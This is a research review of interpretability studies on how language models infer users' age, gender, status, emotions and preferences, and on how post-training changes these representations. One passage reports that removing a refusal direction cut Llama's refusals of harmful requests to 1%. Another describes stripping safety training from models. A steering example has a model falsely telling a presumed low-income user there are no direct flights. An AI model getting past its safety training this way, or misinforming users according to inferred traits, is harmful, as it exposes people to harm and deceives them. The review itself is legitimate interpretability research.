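*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* uses probes to predict a user's age group, gender, education level and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote 13,900 conversations, each with one of these traits specified for the user, so that the correct labels were known. After the user's last message, the researchers added the start of a reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at its last token. The best probes were 94–98% accurate on held-out conversations.

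The team also trained probes at the end of the user's own message, without the inserted phrase. These were slightly less accurate, at 91–96%, but steering with them changed the replies more reliably. For each trait, the researchers steered the model towards opposite kinds of user on 30 questions and asked GPT-4 which reply suited which user. GPT-4 matched them correctly 93–100% of the time, compared with 80–93% for the more accurate probes. The direction that best reveals a trait therefore doesn't necessarily influence replies the most. In one example, the model first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

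Garg found that the wording of these conversations predicts the traits almost as well as the activations do, with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. The probes' high accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the model infers anything about the user beyond what the words make obvious. The socioeconomic probe labels someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, and in a talk, Viegas (2024), a member of the Dashboard team, asked whether it captures attributes of the user or only of the words. A message such as "I park Rolls-Royces for a living" would help to distinguish the two. The steering results are better evidence, because the replies changed while the text stayed the same. But steering might work by making the model more likely to use words associated with wealth or poverty, even if the model doesn't represent anyone as rich or poor.

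A model may also be wrong about its user. If it takes a woman for a man and answers accordingly, a probe that reads "man" has correctly read the model's inference, but a comparison with the user's actual gender will count it as an error. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce addressed this in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025) by measuring "revealed beliefs". They continue the conversation with a question whose answer depends on the trait, such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan.

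The team then trained a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's activations. They studied the tuned 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and trained the decoder on tens of thousands of examples covering 74 traits. They tested it both on traits it hadn't been trained on and on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who also filled in a survey. On PRISM, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender.

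These results suggest that the activations contain somewhat more information about the user than the model gives when asked. But the difference is only five points, and the decoder, itself a language model, could make inferences that the first model never made. The decoder's agreement with the first model's behaviour reduces this concern, but Choi and colleagues could test that agreement on PRISM only for gender and only in the 8B model. For other traits and for the 70B model, every follow-up question they tried heavily biased the answers. They also found that activations from one middle layer were often enough to read a trait, but reliable steering required a decoder that used all the layers.

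*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* looks for a compact summary of what a model infers about its user. The researchers show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. They then ask a second copy the same questions without showing it the conversation. The second copy's only information about the user is a list of 128 numbers, *v* = *Ah*, where *h* is the first copy's activations and *A* is a learned matrix. A second learned matrix, *B*, is used to add this summary to the second copy's activations, changing *h′* to *h′* + *Bv*. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

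*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* reports that the summary preserved nearly all the information about the user that linear probes could read from the full activations. The summary was also much better for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through it changed 78% of the model's answers about the user to the chosen value, compared with 21% for the full activations and 13% for a random direction. But it wasn't very precise, because it also changed 37% of answers about other traits.

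The most important result for unstated states comes from comparing probes trained on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user with probes trained on natural conversations. The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance across the possible answers, and a perfect score is 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on explicit cues scored 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where a probe trained on such conversations scored 0.70. The results for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B were similar. A probe that almost perfectly identifies what users say about themselves may therefore miss much of what the model infers when they don't say it. The scores on natural conversations measure how well a probe recovers the model's own multiple-choice guesses about the user, which may be wrong.

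The three models arranged information about users in similar ways, although different developers had trained them. Similar pretraining text, similar post-training methods, or both could explain this. The study also found that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on what it infers about the user's intentions.

### Lasting traits and passing states

Most of this work on users concerns traits such as age, gender and education, which stay the same throughout a conversation, so each message can add evidence about them. A passing state is harder to read because it can change between messages. Someone may be frightened when asking about a mole and calm a minute later, after a helpful reply. A probe that learns how anxious a person generally is could mistake an anxious person's idle curiosity for fear, or miss terror in someone who is usually relaxed.

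Some studies look at traits closer to temporary states. The 13 attributes in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* include whether the user wants the truth and how much they trust AI, but the labels still come from the model's own guesses. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that the emotion in a user's first message could still be read from the activations hundreds of tokens into the reply. But the message remains in the context, so the model can draw on it again at any point. A lasting signal also doesn't show that the model would notice if the user's feelings changed, and a model that kept responding to an earlier fear could misjudge someone it had already reassured.

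To find out whether post-training changes how models represent users, researchers would need to repeat the matched comparisons on real conversations. They would also need to ask people what they felt or believed when writing, since labels from invented users or a model's guesses can't show whether the base model or the post-trained model is right.

Choosing a prompt for both models would be difficult because a tuned model has learned that "I" in the user's turn means the user, while a base model may treat the same words as part of a transcript, a story or a forum post. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoids the phrase "I believe" when comparing the two kinds of model for this reason. That solution would suit a test about users less well, since the first person is much of what makes the test about them. Researchers could instead give both models transcripts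 with labeled speakers, then run the tuned model again in its own chat format. If a probe did worse on the tuned model in both formats, that would be much stronger evidence of lost information than a drop in only one.

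## Comparing the internals of base and tuned models

Researchers can also compare a base model's activations with those of its tuned version, an approach called model diffing. In the models they have compared, directions for general properties, such as whether a statement is true or how emotions relate to one another, mostly persist after post-training, while directions that control the model's own replies change more. None of these comparisons isolates a user's unstated state, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether post-training degrades how models represent it.

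### Three ways to compare two models

Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' activations are lists of the same length, and a given position tends to play a similar role in both. Separately trained models don't have this correspondence between positions.

The simplest comparison is to fit a probe on one model and apply it unchanged to both. If it works equally well on both, the tuned model still carries the information in the same form. If it fails on the other model, that may mean only that the information is encoded differently there.

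Researchers can instead find the direction for a property separately in each model and compare the two directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions almost always score close to 0, so even 0.5 is a strong resemblance. But even if a tuned model's direction for fear is identical to its base model's, its activations might move less along that direction, or not at all, when a user is afraid.

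Both methods require researchers to choose a property in advance, but a shared dictionary does not. An algorithm breaks both models' activations into thousands of features without any labels, and researchers then check which features matter in only one model.

### Truth stays in place and refusal moves

Du and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, adding other models for some tests. They examined factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence.

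To find where a model stores a fact, the researchers used pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the activations at one word and one layer from the true statement into the model as it read the false one, and measured how far this pushed its answer towards "TRUE". They repeated this at every word and layer to map where the copied activations affected the answer. The maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. However, the researchers first set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which would hide small differences.

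They also copied activations from one model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. The tuned model could apparently still use the old representations of facts, and had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

For truthfulness, the team subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and used the resulting direction as a probe. On six test sets, the base model's probe worked about as well on the instruct model's activations as the instruct model's own probe did, scoring between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher. Steering the instruct model with the base model's direction also changed its answers about as effectively as steering with its own.

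The result for refusal was different. The table shows how often the instruct version of Llama refused requests after the team added a refusal direction to its activations or removed one from them.

| Source of the direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 98% |
| The instruct model itself | 100% | 1% |
| A model with SFT only | 98% | 36% |
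| The base model | 8% | 95% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect in the instruct model. But it was also fairly weak in the base model, where removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, though adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. The team computed each direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and in a model that seldom refuses, this difference may have little to do with refusing. Some of the apparent change between the models could therefore come from measuring the base model's direction poorly.

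The SFT model in the table is the same Llama base model tuned on the Tülu 3 data. It isn't an earlier stage of the instruct model, which is Meta's own. Two separate post-training recipes seem to have produced refusal directions similar enough that one model's direction works in the other.

To study confidence, the team looked at "entropy neurons", which make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing which token is most likely. Base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons don't explain why the two differ in confidence, and the cause remains unknown.

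None of these four properties is a user state. One reading of the results is that post-training changes what it trains directly and mostly preserves what its objectives don't affect. A user's fear could belong to either group. A model can infer fear from the text, as it can infer truth, but preference training also rewards replies that handle fear well, which could change how the model represents it.

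### How a crosscoder looks for new features

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a kind of shared dictionary, in 2024. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the original version often labels features as new when the base model already had them.

For each piece of text, a crosscoder reads both models' activations and produces a single code, which lists how strongly each feature is active. Nearly all of these strengths are zero. Each model has its own decoder, which holds one vector per feature, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from the shared code:

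*h*_base ≈ Σ *f*_j · *d*_j,base and *h*_chat ≈ Σ *f*_j · *d*_j,chat

Here *f*_j is the strength of feature *j*, and the *d* terms are its vectors in the two decoders. (Each sum also includes a constant.) A feature that matters in both models needs a substantial vector in both decoders. If it matters only in the chat model, its base vector should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors, written ‖*d*‖:

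Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖*d*_chat‖ − ‖*d*_base‖) / max(‖*d*_chat‖, ‖*d*_base‖)]

A feature with equal vectors scores 0.5, one with no base vector scores 1, and one with no chat vector scores 0. Minder and colleagues counted features above 0.9 as "chat-only".

The original crosscoder keeps its code sparse with a penalty that multiplies each feature's strength by the summed lengths of its two vectors. This penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

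One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty on vector length reduces a feature's base vector to zero even though the base model has the feature. Suppose a feature has a size of 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and the penalty is 2 per unit of length. For a base vector of length *a*, the squared error plus the penalty is (1 − *a*)² + 2*a*, or 1 + *a*², which is smallest when *a* is zero. For a chat vector of length *c*, the total is (3 − *c*)² + 2*c*, which is smallest when *c* is 2. The feature ends up with a chat vector and no base vector, so Δ is 1. It looks like a product of post-training, though the base model has it at a third of the size.

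The other is latent decoupling ("latent" means a feature). Suppose a feature has the same size in both models. A single shared entry with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of *f* · (1 + 1) = 2*f*. Two separate entries, one for each model and always active together, have a penalty of *f* + *f* = 2*f*. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may split the feature. Post-training would then appear to have created one feature and erased another, when nothing had changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

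To detect these errors, the team takes a suspect feature's chat vector and finds the multiplier that best fits it to the base model's activations. They divide this by the equivalent multiplier for the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the multipliers are 1/2 and 3/2, so the ratio is 1/3. A ratio near 0 indicates a feature specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates a fully shared feature. To tell which error occurred, they repeat the test separately on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. A decoupled feature shows up in the rebuilt part, and a shrunken one in the missed part.

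To fix this, the team replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features across each batch of text, a method called BatchTopK. This removes the pressure to shorten vectors and discourages duplicate entries, because each active duplicate counts toward the limit.

The team tested both versions of the crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the original version's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test, while most of the corrected version's passed. The team then added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, the half of the corrected version's top 3,176 features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%.

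Even the corrected dictionary is far from complete. Using all its features closed only 59% of the gap over whole replies, and the part of the activations it failed to rebuild held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it rebuilt. A feature's absence from the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Chat-specific features that concern the user

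A few of the chat-only features concern the user. One activates when the user states something false, and another when information about the user is missing. Others respond to requests for more detail or for a reply of a certain length. The feature most related to emotion responds mainly to questions about the model itself. Its activation peaks at 57 for "When were you scared?" and at 16 for "When are people scared?"

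Minder and colleagues don't describe a chat-only feature for a user's fear, hope or belief. The false-information feature comes closest, but it could activate on a false claim without representing that the user believes it.

It is also odd that this feature is specific to the chat model, since Du and colleagues found that base models already separate true statements from false ones. The feature may specifically represent a false claim made by a user. Or it may be an existing feature that now activates in different situations. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish new features from existing ones that post-training repurposed.

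About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. When the team replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's only at those markers, the predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as when it used the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of what post-training adds therefore seems to be located where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Researchers often place probes there, so the probes may detect preparation for the reply as well as information about the user.

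Features found only in the base model matter most for claims of erasure. Minder and colleagues left these largely unexplored, along with the shared features, where a representation of a user's fear would appear if it survived post-training.

### Emotion vectors before and after post-training

The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, one of the few such comparisons for a leading assistant. The team had Claude write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who feels the emotion, without naming it. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed the directions along which activations vary most in neutral text. Their reading for an emotion is the cosine similarity between its vector and the model's activations.

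The team applied the same vectors to the base and tuned models on neutral questions and on emotionally challenging prompts, such as one from a user who has withdrawn from friends and family in favor of the AI. The two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the challenging ones. At 0.67, the base model's readings account for about 45% of the variation in the tuned model's, so post-training preserved much of the pattern but also changed it substantially.

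The shifts from base to tuned model were much the same on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, though they were somewhat larger on the challenging ones. Readings rose for subdued emotions such as brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad. They fell for more outward ones, including playful, exuberant and enthusiastic, but also spiteful and obstinate.

The replies changed in a similar way. With the isolated user, the vectors for "empathetic" and "loving" were highly active in both models. The base model's reply described the user's trust as an honor before raising a concern about their isolation, while the tuned model's reply raised the concern immediately. Both models had detected the problem, and post-training mainly changed the tone of the reply. When a user praised the AI as perfect, post-training lowered the activation of the "happy" and "jubilant" vectors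 and raised that of the "uneasy" and "troubled" vectors.

These readings reflect the assistant more than the user because the team took them at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. In a separate test on the tuned model, readings over the start of the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings at this colon, but at only 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message. The difference between the base and tuned models was also larger in later layers, where the team would expect to find the tone of a planned reply.

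The 0.90 correlation fits this interpretation. If post-training had mainly changed how the model infers users' states, the shift should depend on what the user wrote. A similar shift for a routine question and a distressed message looks more like a general change in the assistant's manner. But these figures compare groups of prompts, so they can't show whether the tuned model distinguishes a frightened user from a curious one as well as its base model does.

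Taking readings from the user's turn wouldn't completely solve the problem. In one example, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol. When the team raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" reading rose in later layers while the model was still processing the user's words. The user isn't terrified, so the reading must reflect the danger of the situation. With the mole message, a high reading for fear could likewise mean that the model represents the user as frightened or moles as dangerous.

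### Do the vectors keep their meaning?

Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that each vector means the same thing in both models and didn't measure whether the directions had moved. Some evidence supports this assumption. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), an appendix to the Anthropic study reports that steering the base model along emotion vectors changed its preferences.

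*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) built emotion vectors separately for the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using the same 205,200 stories for all six models. For each model, Hollowell tabulated how similar each emotion's vector is to every other's. Agreement between the base and tuned tables was above 0.99 out of 1 at every size. The main axis still ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions after tuning. Tuning made small changes, such as weakening the match between the second axis and human ratings of how intense each emotion is.

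This is good evidence that the relations among emotions survive tuning, but it doesn't directly test Anthropic's assumption. If tuning rotated all 171 vectors together, the similarities between them would stay the same, but a vector from one model would no longer work in the other.

Preserving these relations is also a fairly weak test. Part of the structure is already in the models' token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes the text. When Hollowell tested whether emotions from one half of the story topics could be matched to the same emotions in the other half, a method that only counted words did as well as one that used activations. A tuned model could also represent dread as similar to panic and still fail to detect either in a user's message.

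Hollowell also applied one set of vectors to both the base and tuned models on 500 neutral dialogues, much as the Anthropic team had done with its prompts. The two models' readings correlated at more than 0.99 at all three sizes. Most of this agreement came from each model's average activation, which adds a constant to each emotion's reading regardless of the text. After Hollowell subtracted the average, the correlations were 0.83 for the 2B model, 0.95 for the 27B model and −0.12 for the 9B model.

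For example, suppose the average activation gives three emotions readings of 10, 5 and 1 in both models. A message changes these readings by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1 in one model and by −0.2, +0.1 and −0.1 in the other. The total readings correlate at 0.998, even though the message shifted each one in opposite directions in the two models.

The same problem could affect the Anthropic figures, because part of the 0.83 and 0.67 may come from the models' average activations and not from their responses to the prompts. A change in the average activation from post-training could also, on its own, produce similar shifts on neutral and challenging prompts. But Hollowell's dialogues contained little emotion, so the result for the 9B model may not apply to emotional messages.

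The move towards subdued emotions may be specific to Claude. Hollowell found at most a weak relationship between Gemma's shifts and Claude's. In the 27B Gemma model, tuning lowered "reflective" and "nostalgic" and raised "docile", "indifferent" and "anxious", whereas "reflective" rose in Claude. The three Gemma models' shifts didn't match one another closely either.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) suggests that tuning can affect emotion representations differently in different model families. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, representations of texts about the same emotion became more alike after tuning, and different emotions became easier to separate. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.044 to 0.091. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score fell from 0.089 to 0.038.

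The Gemma result is compatible with Hollowell's, because an average over 1,200 stories can stay in place even if individual texts scatter more widely around it. A user's message is an individual text, so how well individual texts separate is probably more relevant to an assistant than where the averages lie.

### Representing the other speaker's emotion

Claude's separate set of vectors for the other speaker's emotion comes closer to representing a user's state, because the other speaker during the assistant's turn is the user. Sofroniew and colleagues tested these vectors by using them to steer Claude's reply to the message "Hi, Claude." The vector for an afraid current speaker made Claude sound afraid and ask for help, while the vector for an afraid other speaker made it offer reassurance. The vector for an angry other speaker made it apologize. The other-speaker vectors evidently affect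 how Claude responds to a person, but they may combine the user's emotion with the assistant's reaction. For instance, the vector for an angry other speaker most resembled the current-speaker vectors for sorry, guilty and docile.

The team also looked for vectors that represent concealed emotion, using dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another, such as a man who calmly discusses missing a promotion he desperately needed. The resulting vectors became active when the context implied an emotion that the speaker didn't show. The anger vector, for example, responded when people who may have been angry said "I am not angry". Steering towards these vectors usually made a speaker deny the emotion, so the team concluded that they represent the act of deflecting it rather than the hidden feeling. They might still respond to a user who hides their worry about a mole by insisting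 that it is nothing.

The team describes these experiments only for the tuned model. The comparison with the base model used the story vectors, which resemble the current-speaker vectors. At the colon before the reply, the current speaker is the assistant, not the user. A better test of how the models represent the user would be to find the other-speaker vectors separately in the base and tuned models and read both at the start of the reply.

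### What would count as evidence of loss?

These studies support the limited claim that tuned models keep much of their base models' ability to separate truth from falsehood, as well as the broad relations among emotion concepts. A tuned model therefore probably still has the concepts it would need to represent a frightened user. But neither a small angle nor a preserved table of similarities can show whether the model applies those concepts to a particular message.

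The evidence for loss is weaker still, because each method can indicate a loss that didn't happen. A convincing case for erasure would have to show that freshly trained probes do worse on the tuned model in more than one format, and that steering the model along its best direction doesn't change how it treats the user.

Claims that post-training changes what a model expresses are easier to support, because post-training directly trains the assistant's replies and researchers can observe them. The Anthropic study is reasonable evidence of such a change in Claude. To find out which part of post-training caused it, researchers have to vary one part while holding the rest fixed.

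## Experiments that change one part of the training

If a released assistant is worse than its base model at inferring users' unstated states, comparing the two can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because the developer has added example replies, preference judgments, safety training and often reasoning training. Comparing assistants from different developers is even less informative, because their pretraining differs too. Chance also affects the results, since two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, produce slightly different models.

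A controlled training run changes one part of the training and keeps the rest the same. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this approach to trace where 32 cognitive biases come from. One of them is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. One measure of this bias runs from −1 to 1. The developers' own tuning raised it from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5-11B and lowered it from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo-7B, so someone comparing only the released models could reach opposite conclusions about tuning, depending on the model.

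The team then trained both base models on both sets of instruction data, with three random seeds for each combination. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, and changing the seed made only a small difference. The team measured the models' own biases, not their representations of users, but the same design can be used to study either.

Most controlled experiments on theory of mind and on beliefs about users start from an instruction-tuned model. They show how further training affects an assistant, but the same training may affect a base model differently.

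### Safety training and the attribution of minds

Developers often want assistants not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. In people, seeing minds in animals and machines may draw on the same abilities as understanding other people, so training a model not to see minds in them could also make it worse at understanding people. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, looked for this harm in three tuned models, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They compared each model with a version from which they had largely removed the effect of safety training.

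Without that effect, the models rated almost everything as having more of a mind. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings rose by 2.28 points for chatbots, 2.13 for other technology and 1.62 for animals. Ratings for humans rose by only 0.74 (p = .050). The models also became more likely to describe themselves as conscious.

Theory-of-mind scores barely changed. In the table, a positive change means a model did better without the effect of safety training, which would suggest that safety training harms performance.

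| Test | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA (statements about characters' mental states) | 70 | +2.38 | 3.74 | −5.0 to +9.7 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | 200 | −4.17 | 2.52 | −9.1 to +0.8 |
| SimpleToM (predicting behaviour from what someone knows) | 400 | +0.75 | 1.60 | −2.4 to +3.9 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the tests could easily have missed a modest loss. A test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 10.5 points on MoToMQA, 7.1 on Hi-ToM and 4.5 on SimpleToM. When the models answered without reasoning first, the estimates for MoToMQA and Hi-ToM changed sign, to −3.33 and +2.00, so both are probably mostly noise. SimpleToM provides the best evidence against a large loss. Its estimate without reasoning was +0.33 with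 a standard error of 0.91, which makes a loss of more than about two points unlikely.

The design also limits what the result can show about erasure. Removing the effect of safety training from a finished model may reveal an ability that the training suppressed, but it won't necessarily restore information that the training destroyed. To test for erasure, researchers would have to train one model with safety data and another without it.

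Kim and colleagues also compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B. They measured the cosine similarity between a safety direction and two others, one for attributing minds to nonhuman things and one for correctly judging characters' mental states (theory of mind). Averaged over 32 layers, the similarity between safety and mind attribution fell by 0.167 after tuning (p < .001), as if the model had learned to represent such attributions as unsafe. The similarity between safety and theory of mind changed by 0.001 (p = .956).

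This is evidence that tuning did not entangle theory of mind with safety in this model. As with Hollowell's emotion vectors, a preserved angle doesn't show that the direction stayed the same. The instruct version also went through all of Meta's post-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

### Can training improve theory of mind?

Three teams trained Qwen2.5 instruct models on theory-of-mind questions with known answers, and their conclusions conflict.

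*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT on the correct answers with reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct answer after written reasoning. Reinforcement learning scored 6.0 points higher on stories, 2.08 higher on conversations and 10.55 higher on tasks with visual input. The last figure doesn't match the paper's results table, where the average gain is 7.45. On stories, the whole advantage came from second-order questions. On conversations, reinforcement learning scored 3.6 points higher on intentions but 1.2 points lower on emotions.

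Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found that reinforcement learning produced large gains only on tests similar to the training data. On FANToM, a test that uses conversations characters join and leave, accuracy rose from 27.0% to over 90% in every model trained on it. On OpenToM, a set of stories held out of training, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the model before reinforcement learning.

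Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found that supervised fine-tuning usually matched or beat reinforcement learning, and that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer could score well with almost no reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%.

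| Study | Starting models | Training questions | Tests of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 3B and 7B | OpenToM, ToMATO and two visual datasets | ToMATO and ExploreToM, after training on OpenToM |
| Sarangi and Salam | 7B | Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM | OpenToM, and FANToM questions that ask for a list |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.5B to 7B | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi, plus harder or rewritten versions of the training stories |

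The training data probably explains most of the conflict between the 2026 paper and Sarangi and Salam's. Model size can't explain it, because both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhong and colleagues checked eight datasets for shortcuts, simple rules that give the right answer without reasoning about minds. They found shortcuts in four (Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi), which include every dataset the two 2025 papers used for training.

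Hi-ToM is the worst case. When asked where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks the tangerine is, a model can ignore Chloe and Lily and name where the tangerine was when Oliver left the room. This rule gives the right answer to 95% of all the questions, and to 99% of those with the most nesting.

The shortcut would explain an odd result in Sarangi and Salam's paper. After training on questions with up to three levels of nesting, their model scored 73.3% on the simplest belief questions but 94.2% on questions with four levels, which the training did not include. Questions with more nesting should be harder, and they were for the untrained model. The shortcut is also a reason to give little weight to the Hi-ToM result for safety training.

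Zhong and colleagues reproduced the older findings by training on ExploreToM. SFT slightly outperformed reinforcement learning with reasoning on that dataset, and both methods lowered the 7B model's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to about 35%.

Even with clean training data, the evidence for a general skill is modest. After training on OpenToM, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on ToMATO, the conversation test, from 67.5% to 70.4%, while SFT lowered it to 56.8%. The gain on ExploreToM was larger, at nine points, but that test has shortcuts. Better evidence comes from stories in which the team changed a detail to reverse the right answer, such as "like" to "dislike". On OpenToM, this change lowered accuracy by 17.1 points for the model trained with SFT and by 7.9 for the one trained with reinforcement learning, so the second model, which was trained to reason, seems to have relied more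 on the details of the story.

SFT on narrow data can also harm performance on unrelated tasks. Lu and colleagues found that it reduced scores on a mathematics test to nearly zero, while reinforcement learning left them unchanged. The SFT models may have learned to give only an answer without working through the problem, so their low final scores don't necessarily mean that they lost their mathematical ability.

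All this training used questions with a correct answer that a program can check, which is seldom available for a user's fear or hope.

### Learning what a user wants from their choices

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying users' unstated states. It examines models that must infer a simulated user's unstated flight preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred.

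Each user has a hidden list of weights, θ, for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The value of a flight is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights, and the user always prefers the flight with the highest value. An ideal assistant would update its beliefs after each choice with Bayes' rule:

*P*(θ | all choices so far) ∝ *P*(latest choice | θ) · *P*(θ | earlier choices)

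For example, if the user picks an expensive nonstop flight over a cheap one with two stops, the assistant assigns a lower probability to preference weights that make price matter most. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value under its current probabilities.

The team used SFT to train two versions of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on this task, one to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other to choose the flights that users truly preferred. The copying model agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the model trained on true answers 69%, while the starting model was close to the 33% expected by chance. This measure favors the copying model, which was trained to match the ideal assistant. But training on true answers may also be a poor way to teach a model to weigh evidence. After one or two rounds, nobody could know the user's preferences, so this training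 rewards guesses that the evidence doesn't yet support.

Probes could recover beliefs about the user's preferences from both trained models, but hardly at all from the starting model. The probes' scores measure divergence from the ideal assistant's beliefs, where 0 is a perfect match. Before the final choice, the best scores were 0.25 for the copying model and 0.40 for the model trained on true answers. A probe that assigned equal probability to all weights would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

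Within the trained models, however, the quality of the decoded belief in a given case had no detectable relation to how closely the model's choice probabilities matched the ideal assistant's. Tsvilodub and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the belief irrelevant, because a model can represent a user's preferences accurately and still make the wrong choice when two flights are almost equally good.

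To test whether the models' recommendations depended on their beliefs about the user, the team blended in activations typical of a user with a strong preference, such as one for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied it should and stayed the same otherwise. The copying model scored 0.77 on this test, and the model trained on true answers scored 0.52, close to chance.

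In another test, the researchers used the ideal assistant's formula to calculate the best flight from the beliefs their probes had decoded. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the copying model, but from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true answers. The second model's activations contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't fully use, as the disuse hypothesis predicts, and the choice of training target affected how much went unused.

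The study shows that post-training can add a representation of something a user hasn't said, at least when good answers depend on it. But it doesn't show whether ordinary post-training causes disuse, because the starting model was already an assistant. The users were also simulated, with fixed preferences and no feelings.

### Changing what a model expects of its users

Training could also change a model's conclusions about users without affecting how well it reads their messages, by changing its prior, the probability it assigns to bad intentions before reading a message. Suppose that users with bad intentions are three times as likely to send a particular ambiguous request as users with good ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that uses this ratio should put the chance of bad intentions at about 3% if its prior is 1%, and at 75% if its prior is 50%.

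Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed these expectations directly. They drew on public reports of real use to write 1,625 scenarios in which people use AI assistants, then had a language model turn the scenarios into four matched sets of news articles, research papers, forum threads and similar documents. Matching documents describe the same kind of task and setting but differ in the users' main motive, which is to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate goals, or simply to finish the task. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 documents from each set, with three random seeds.

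Each model came to endorse the account of users in the documents it was trained on. Even when text about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training tokens and the rest was ordinary web text, the model endorsed that account 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

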